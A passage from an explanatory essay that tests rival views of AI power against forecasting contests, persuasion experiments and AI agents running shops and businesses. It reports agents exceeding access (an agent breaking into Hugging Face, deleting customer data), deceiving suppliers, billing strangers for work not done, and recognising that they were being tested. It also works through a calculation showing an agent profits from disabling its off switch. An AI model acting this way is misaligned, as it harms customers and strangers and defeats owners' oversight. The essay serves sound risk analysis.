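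Alexander agrees that there must be a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. He says that in 1980 people would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", a small group of people who consistently did better than earlier forecasters, and later methods for combining forecasts did better than individual superforecasters. He thinks it would be odd if progress stopped with these methods.

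Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They say Alexander takes them to mean a fixed biological limit, when their point is that human ability grows with tools and training. The lowest possible forecasting error can also fall over time, for instance when polling improves. They claim that a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything useful out of the available data, so forecasting isn't like chess, where huge amounts of calculation give a machine a decisive advantage.

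Narayanan and Kapoor reject Alexander's larger argument for a similar reason. His group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become able enough to overcome today's obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better model would still need permission to run a clinical trial, for example, and would have to wait for the results.

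If AI counts as part of human ability, an AI on its own can hardly ever win a contest against people, because they can use the best AI and any improvement in it helps both sides. Testing whether the people add anything would be more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they no longer do in chess, where a human with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. If the same became true of forecasting, people using AI would still be powerful, but most of the skill would come from the AI.

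### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly tests AI systems against people. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions about the following months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots.

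Metaculus then made a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions. It combined each team's forecasts into one, usually by taking the middle value, and scored the teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results for the following tournament.

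| Tournament | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals won every time, but their lead almost disappeared in 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the spring score runs from −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the professionals or slightly better. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

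Individual professionals still have an advantage. In the spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in the summer four of them did. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1 because the weaker bots made its forecast worse.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, averaged 0.101, while the superforecasters averaged 0.081. The institute estimated that models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would probably catch up in late 2026.

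AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It describes the result as parity rather than a win for AI.

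Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that this contest was unfair. The superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, although research shows that teams do better, and they updated their forecasts very little. Good Judgment also objects that some of the "market questions" were really about sports results or temperature records, which suit a system that is good at looking things up.

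The most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives them the current price, which is already a good forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. An AI could repeat the price and look like an expert without understanding the event. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. After allowing for luck across so many tests, it found that none had reliably beaten the price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both came close to doing so. The copying problem therefore makes it hard to measure the skill of either group on these questions.

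Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market, largely because it relied on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% at one point. The superforecasters were right, but a single decision is little evidence of who forecasts better.

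The Metaculus tournaments avoid some of these problems, because the professionals answer new questions each season and the bots can't see their forecasts. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus as a place where people led "by a large margin", which was true until 2025. Metaculus also gives AI a harder test than the studies that claim AI beats people but ask models about past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that information about the outcomes can leak into such tests.

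Some observers think AI has already gone further. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that a bot was leading another Metaculus contest and that AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but founders whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it, so the tournaments are much better evidence.

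Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, since no bot team has shown a clear lead over a team of professionals. The trend is less favorable to it, though, because the gap shrank from 20 points to less than one in little over a year. If trained people are near the limit, the bots should now level off. The small change between spring and summer 2026 fits that idea, but it could also be a brief pause before the bots pull ahead. Most of the questions also weren't about geopolitics, so the tournaments don't test their exact claim.

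An AI that only matches a good team of human forecasters could still change who has power. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A cheap AI of the same quality would give a small group the kind of advice that only governments and large companies could easily buy before.

That advice would be most useful to a planner if it included conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if some other event occurred. Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges. An AI can be good at predicting who will win an election without being good at predicting what effect a particular campaign would have. A strategist, or an AI trying to gain power, needs the second skill more.

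### Persuading people against their own interests

The persuasion prediction is harder to test than an election forecast, because researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into ruining themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises the earlier tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, where participants had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In some tests, they only had to say whether they believed a claim. In another, they gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. The researchers who ran these tests had warned that the work wasn't meant as social science.

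Experiments from 2025 show that AI can be very persuasive when little is at stake. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues studied 900 people who debated social and political topics online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political views, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people. The participants changed what they said they believed, but weren't asked to make any sacrifice.

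A quiz experiment comes closer to the prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers while a persuader in a chat tried to steer them towards a particular choice. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Following a persuader who argued for a wrong answer cost people money, but they did so about 46% of the time with Claude and about 35% of the time with a human.

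This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but not decisively. Their prediction is about trained people, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not professional negotiators or fraudsters. The quiz takers also thought they were choosing the right answer. Claude deceived them about a fact they were unsure of, which is easier than convincing someone to do something they know will hurt them. But a lot of real fraud also works by deception, so the result is still relevant to serious harm.

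The largest of these experiments suggests that persuasiveness depends on more than general ability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, a larger effect than using a bigger model or tailoring arguments to the person. The training also made the models' claims less accurate. A developer or political group could therefore make a model unusually persuasive, and potentially harmful, without improving its reasoning.

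None of these experiments compares AI with skilled human manipulators over weeks, with a victim's savings or safety at stake. The lawsuits over ChatGPT involve long conversations and much greater harm, but they don't show whether a person with the same access to the victim would have been more persuasive. The prediction about persuading people against their interests is weaker than it was in April 2025, but nobody has refuted it.

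### Famous proofs and modest productivity

If ability translated quickly into power, AI's success in mathematics should by now have had visible effects elsewhere. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

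AI's abilities seem to have had little effect on the economy so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US economic output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the effect of the accompanying stock market boom is included. These gains come from spending on AI and from shareholders feeling richer, not from anything the AI does. Furman called the signs that AI is making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

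Narayanan and Kapoor can say they expected this, because they separate new AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the slow process by which people change how they work. Electricity, for example, made little difference to productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large benefits came once they redesigned factories around production lines.

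Mathematics also fits their view because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything or getting a regulator's approval, and a failed attempt hurts nobody. Similarly, AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because it could play against itself and lose without harming anyone. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where developers couldn't let them crash millions of times. On this view, it isn't surprising that AI has done so much in mathematics while changing the average office so little.

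But the mathematics could also support Alexander's side, because Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world mental tasks, and some of the world's best mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades. Alexander doubts that the slow development of driverless cars shows a permanent limit, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months and an AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need two decades of practice.

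He would also expect AI's power to show up late in the national economy. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the first important users are the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. An AI company can adopt a new model in days and use it to build the next one, while the productivity of shops and hospitals barely moves. The average time people spend using AI can also be a poor measure of its power. In August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. But Alexander points out that one short conversation with an AI can affect a national policy if the right official is asking.

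The two accounts would be easier to tell apart if their predictions had dates. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter that a new breakthrough shouldn't count against their view, because they predict slow effects even when abilities improve quickly. Several more years of astonishing AI results with only modest productivity growth would support them. A sudden rise in productivity across many industries would be hard for them to explain, but a rapid gain in AI's power inside a few companies or armies might not show up in productivity figures until later.

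Average productivity is the wrong measure of how much harm AI can do, because it depends on how quickly millions of firms retrain their staff, satisfy regulators and decide that a tool is reliable enough. Criminals can skip these steps, as the people behind the autumn's rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks did. A hospital might need years to decide that an AI is safe to use on its patients, but someone attacking the hospital can start using one immediately.

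## How do AI systems come to hold money and authority?

An AI that is good enough to run a business still needs money, accounts and permission to do it, and people usually provide these. It may also earn money and spend it on its next project. It can take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Hugging Face. Even an AI with no access can decide what happens if the people it advises always follow its advice.

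A bookkeeper at a small firm could gain financial power in much the same ways as an AI system. The owner might grant the bookkeeper signing rights. The bookkeeper might also save money from a second job, steal a password, or prepare payments for an owner who approves them without reading them.

### Why people might free an AI

Developers might choose to free an AI system, although discussions of AI control often imagine them trying to confine one that wants to escape. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala gives five kinds of reason for freeing an AI. A company might expect to make more money, or fear losing to a competitor that has already freed its own AI. A criminal or terrorist might want the system to do damage. Someone might think it wrong to keep an AI confined. People might feel confident that the system is safe, because they trust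 its values or think it can't do much harm. A desperate person, such as someone close to death, might feel they have nothing to lose.

Misplaced confidence is a particular danger with AI systems that have uneven abilities. A company that sees its AI fail at simple office work may conclude that the AI can safely have wide access, even though it excels at the one thing that makes that access dangerous. Sotala's list also covers only deliberate decisions, so it leaves out cases like PocketOS, where nobody decided to let an AI delete customer data.

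Sotala also describes an AI that is "confined but effectively in control". Officially it only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. In a longer version, Google makes increasingly questionable decisions on its AI adviser's recommendation until it dominates the world. Keeping such an adviser away from bank accounts would achieve little, because the staff would make the payments it recommended.

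Even a perfect record is limited evidence that an adviser is reliable. An adviser that has been right 100 times in a row could still have a true error rate of 3%, since an adviser with that rate would achieve such a streak about one time in 20. People also can't use the record to judge how well the adviser will handle new kinds of question. An AI system with uneven abilities could earn people's trust by forecasting sales and then give terrible advice about a lawsuit with the same apparent confidence.

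People sometimes follow a system even when its record is imperfect. Australian officials kept sending out Robodebt's demands after tribunals had rejected the calculation behind them. Sotala's adviser is therefore an extreme case of a more common situation, in which an employee finds it easier to follow a system than to challenge it.

### Claude's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the best-documented test of an AI with a little money and authority. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses.

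The AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, started with some cash and instructions to make a profit. It chose what to sell, set prices, decided when to restock and talked to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could search the web and keep notes. Claudius wasn't told that its email tool couldn't send real emails, or that Andon Labs was playing the part of the wholesaler. Andon's staff stocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

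Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful substances, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

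On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff reminded it that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It eventually decided, wrongly, that someone had changed it as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

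None of this did much damage, because little money was at stake and people handled everything physical. Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the mistakes, and it tried them in a second phase, which it described in December in *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item and check prices in a web browser. Anthropic still gave it no access to payment systems, so a person had to approve every purchase.

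The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Making Claudius follow a procedure helped most. It had to check both the price and the delivery date before quoting either.

Adding an AI manager helped much less. Anthropic put another agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius to stop it giving away money. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so the manager had many of Claudius's blind spots.

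Claudius also made mistakes about what it was allowed to do. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them about a 1958 law that bans such contracts. When staff voted on a name for the AI manager, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the company's actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to take back control. An agent this easy to persuade can give its access to anyone who talks to it, including people its owner doesn't trust.

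### AI managers with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger budgets and real employees. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, received $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. According to Fortune (2026), it hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay and legal protections.

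Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. By August the shop had lost almost $40,000 in five months, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), which cites *Time* magazine.

That month Luna became known for its part in a worker's dismissal, which *Time* first reported in Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026). The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, explains that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The word "fired" in the headlines therefore overstates what Luna could do. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone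 had to remind it.

How much that review protects workers depends on whether Andon Labs would ever reject a recommendation. If it approved every one, Luna would in effect have the power to dismiss people, much like Sotala's adviser. A single case can't show whether Andon Labs would refuse, especially when most human managers would probably have done the same as Luna.

An Andon Labs café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that an agent called Mona ran the café with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But about a month after opening in mid-April, the café had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the money went on setting up, and some on 3,000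 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that old orders dropped out of Mona's context window, so it no longer had a record of what it had already bought. Getting permits and opening accounts were separate tasks with a clear end, but ordering the right amount of bread every day requires a reliable memory. A system like Mona can therefore complete all the steps needed to take charge of a business and still be bad at running it.

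### Can an AI earn its own money?

An AI that made a steady profit could pay for more computing power, hire people and depend less on whoever first funded it. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* uses a simulation to test part of the ability to make a profit. A model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on its final bank balance. It has to pay $2 a day for the spot, find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

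These were the leading scores in late September 2026. The newest come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the estimate for a person comes from Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

| Player | Average final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
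| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Strong human strategy (Andon Labs' estimate) | about $63,000 | 100% |

The best model made about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could make, though nobody seems to have checked that estimate by having people play. Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores. The line rises by $822 a month, so models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. This is a weak forecast because other AI abilities have grown faster than a straight line.

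Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and in November the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable worked out that it was in a test and remembered details from a paper about the benchmark. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that complaints were exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, missing bulk discounts. Its low rank may understate how much it could earn when it thinks the money is real.

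The same problem affects the evidence on honesty. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. If the models knew that the suppliers weren't real, their deception could be closer to bluffing at poker than to fraud.

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs let three leading models start five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a US bank account and a debit card, that its agent could create more agents to help, and that all 15 businesses lost money.

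The figures on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page add up to a loss of $2,742 from the $15,000. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a loss of only $89 per business. It sold nothing, but it had spent very little on advertising. Few people could build a profitable company in 77 hours, so the test is weak evidence of what these models could earn in a year. It does show that giving a capable model a bank account is not enough to produce an income quickly.

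An earlier experiment did more harm. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, an unlocked computer, 72 hours and instructions to make as much money as possible. They had no revenue, spent about $360 on purchases and cost about another $2,800 to run. Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam.

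Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, but the agents had sent out $12,431 in bills altogether. If strangers had paid just over a quarter of that, the experiment would have covered its costs. An AI that is bad at business might still make money by cheating. Sending a thousand false invoices would take less judgement than inventing a product people want, and the AI could make a profit even if almost nobody paid.

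### Limiting what an AI can reach and do

Andon Labs banned its 15 businesses from messaging strangers, the activity that caused most of the damage in Bottleneck Labs' experiment. This limit works without making the model more honest.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) base a general approach on such limits. They work at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Researchers still can't reliably say which abilities or tendencies would lead an AI to escape human control, so Stix and colleagues focus on things outside the model that people can change now.

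An organisation that plans to use an AI system should consider its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the job the system does and the place where it does it. An error in a power grid or an army can spread to other systems, so the organisation should work through possible chains of failure before using AI there. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as a web browser or an email account. The organisation should ask whether the job needs each one, and consider everything the system could do with it. Permissions are what the system is allowed to do with the things it can reach.

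In Project Vend's second phase, an AI agent called Claudius ran an office snack shop, where a bad decision costs little. Claudius had a web browser, which can be used to buy things as well as look up prices. To limit purchases, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay.

The rule for permissions is "least privilege", a principle from computer security that Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. A program gets only the access it needs, so one that prints invoices can read the list of customers but can't delete it. Stix and colleagues extend this caution to the choice of job and tools. Unlike ordinary software, a very advanced AI might talk its users into giving it more access, and they plan for this too.

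Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a program that prints invoices, because someone has to know in advance what the task needs. Agents are useful partly because they work this out themselves. An agent told to fix a bug might need one file or fifty, and one told to make money could find a use for nearly anything. Narrow limits make the agent stop and ask, which takes staff time, so its owner has a reason to loosen them each time it does well.

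Stix and colleagues think this kind of pressure will probably lead society into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be an AI with bad goals or a malfunction. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, even if someone solved the problem of giving AI good values, because nobody can rule out every malfunction.

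A small yearly risk can add up to a large one if it stays the same. If the chance of a trigger were 1% every year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 39%. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year as people learned from smaller accidents, the total would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues don't estimate these chances, so their argument supports preparing emergency plans and monitoring more than it supports expecting disaster by any particular date.

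### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

So far, the company running an AI has also set the AI's limits. With military AI, the developer, the customer and the courts may all try to influence those limits. Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work.

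On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

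Claude's abilities stayed the same throughout, but its permitted uses depended on the terms Anthropic offered, whether the government accepted them, and what judges allowed. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control how much power an AI gets, at least for now. It doesn't show that they will use this control to make AI safer. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on Claude's use, and the government responded by treating the company as a threat.

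The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry that a supplier could change or restrict a system during a war. But a developer's power to change a model is also one of the main ways to correct it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A customer who removes that power has to be able to notice and fix problems without the developer's help.

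### Does AI give its owners power or absorb it?

Governments and companies want advanced AI because they expect it to make them more powerful, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". By AGI he means a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable people. His later essay, *Control Inversion*, makes the same claim about superintelligent agents.

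A general might let an AI direct soldiers in a battle because it reacts faster than any officer. The army becomes stronger, but the general, though still formally in command, makes fewer of the decisions. If the enemy does the same, the general could lose by taking those decisions back.

Whoever grants an AI system access can take it away. Andon Labs can cancel a debit card, Bottleneck Labs shut down its agents' accounts, and Anthropic reversed Mihir's promotion. None of these agents could stop its owner, and most needed people to carry out even basic tasks. Aguirre's claim describes such systems poorly, because they depend on their owners far more than the reverse.

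Revoking access works only if the owner notices a problem in time, and that takes a lot of attention. A model running the simulated vending machine in Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens per run. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need between one and a half and two and a half working years to read it all. A sensible supervisor would read only the payments and emails, or have another AI do the reading. But checking only payments and emails could miss the reasons behind a bad decision, and the case of Seymour Cash shows the risk of relying on another AI.

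The owner also has to be able to manage without the AI. Anthropic could close its snack shop without losing much. A bank that relied on an AI to find security flaws faster than attackers could would be much less willing to switch it off, even if the AI did everything else badly. A single strength can therefore make an uneven system hard to give up, well before whole societies depend on AI.

Aguirre wants governments to block AI systems that combine all three properties he describes, and to encourage AI tools that people control, including powerful ones. He notes that current systems tend to lack at least one of the properties. Some, for example, are capable but narrow, while others are general but need constant oversight.

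An owner in a hurry can quickly give an AI more autonomy without making it any more intelligent. If Anthropic had let Claudius, its AI shopkeeper, pay suppliers without asking anyone, Claudius would have had more autonomy but the same underlying model, with the same poor judgment about buying tungsten cubes.

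## Must an AI be conscious, hostile or badly motivated to be dangerous?

Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, lost Anthropic's money without appearing to want to. Some critics of AI risk think a machine can't really want to do harm, so they think the fear of AI turning against people is confused. The philosopher John Searle argued that computers aren't conscious and therefore have no motives. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun accept that a machine can have goals, but deny that intelligence would make it want to dominate anyone.

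### Searle's argument from consciousness

Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and another book in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He distinguished facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, such as the height of a mountain, from facts that hold only because people treat something in a certain way, such as the value of a banknote. According to COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)*, a short summary of the review, Searle put human consciousness in the first group and machine consciousness in the second. When a computer adds 2 and 2, its electrical states change, but they mean "4" only to a person who reads them that way.

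In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) quotes Searle's conclusion that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle accepted that consciousness makes no difference to whether a computer can fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought we should fear a malicious machine only if its malice was real, and that real malice requires consciousness.

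This concession weakens Searle's argument, because a computer that can fly a plane without being conscious can also crash one. Searle could answer that he was only denying that computers would rise up by themselves, and a crash isn't an uprising. But an uprising doesn't require feelings either. Suppose a program predicts how each possible action would affect its score, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. If that action is disabling its off switch, the program will do it, whether or not it feels anything.

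The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits Searle with pointing out real ambiguities in our ideas of mind but criticizes him for barely engaging with Bostrom's ideas. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make the same point about the wider debate. They say the usual arguments assume only that an AI will be very good at tasks that help it gain power, not that it will be conscious, become a person or have humanlike desires.

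Searle's view still matters for blame. If the agent that deleted PocketOS's data has no inner life, its "confession" doesn't express guilt, and the responsibility belongs to the people who built it and gave it access. He is also right that the word "wants" can mislead. Saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen is useful for predicting its next move, but not for predicting what it would do outside chess. Anyone who says that an AI wants to survive should be able to point to behaviour that this explains.

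### Zador and LeCun on the drive to dominate

In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and clever ones could gain status and have more children. But intelligence is an adaptation, like horns, and doesn't create an urge to rule any more than horns do. AI systems didn't evolve by competing for mates or territory, so there is no reason to expect them to have that urge unless someone builds it in.

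Bostrom agrees with much of this. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that's true, greater intelligence alone won't make an AI either power-hungry or kind. Bostrom and the two scientists disagree about whether an AI must want power for its own sake in order to seek it. A company, for example, can take over a market because its owners want money, even if they don't care about being in charge.

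Language models could also pick up a survival instinct from the human writing they learn from, which is full of people fighting to stay alive and get ahead. In some of Anthropic's tests, models facing replacement wrote things like "Self-preservation is critical". Bales and colleagues add that people might deliberately give an AI goals that involve seeking power. Zador and LeCun are still right that nobody should take an urge to dominate for granted, so people who predict power-seeking have to explain where it would come from.

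### Why almost any goal could lead to power-seeking

The standard explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims help with many different final goals. These aims include getting resources, staying in operation and improving one's own abilities. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called them "drives" that an advanced AI would have unless its designers counteracted them, and Bostrom later developed the idea.

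Suppose an AI agent's only goal is to finish a firm's annual accounts by the end of March. It has a 70% chance of finishing in time with its current computers, and would have an 85% chance with more computing power. There is also a 20% chance that the owner will switch it off in February.

| Plan | Calculation | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Just do the accounts | 0.80 × 0.70 | 56% |
| Get more computing power | 0.80 × 0.85 | 68% |
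| Stop the owner from switching it off | 1 × 0.70 | 70% |
| Do both | 1 × 0.85 | 85% |

An agent that cares only about finishing will choose the last plan. It has nothing against the owner and sets no value on its own survival, but it can't finish the accounts if it's switched off. The table would look much the same if the goal were to cure a disease or prove a theorem. Bales and colleagues give the theorem example, noting that an AI could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

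The result changes if resistance is risky. Say there is a 30% chance that the owner catches the agent interfering with the switch and shuts it down for good. Interfering then gives the agent a 49% chance of finishing with its current computers, compared with 56% if it does nothing. Interfering is the better plan only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. An agent with this goal would therefore leave the switch alone while it was too clumsy to get the risk below 20%, and start to interfere once it became skilled enough, even though its goal hadn't changed.

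In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) use instrumental convergence in an argument that it's possible to build an AI that threatens humanity's existence. The argument is that it's possible to build an AI with a decisive advantage over people, and that people may not be able to control it. The AI could have any goals, because its goals don't depend on its intelligence, and it would probably adopt intermediate aims that conflict with human interests.

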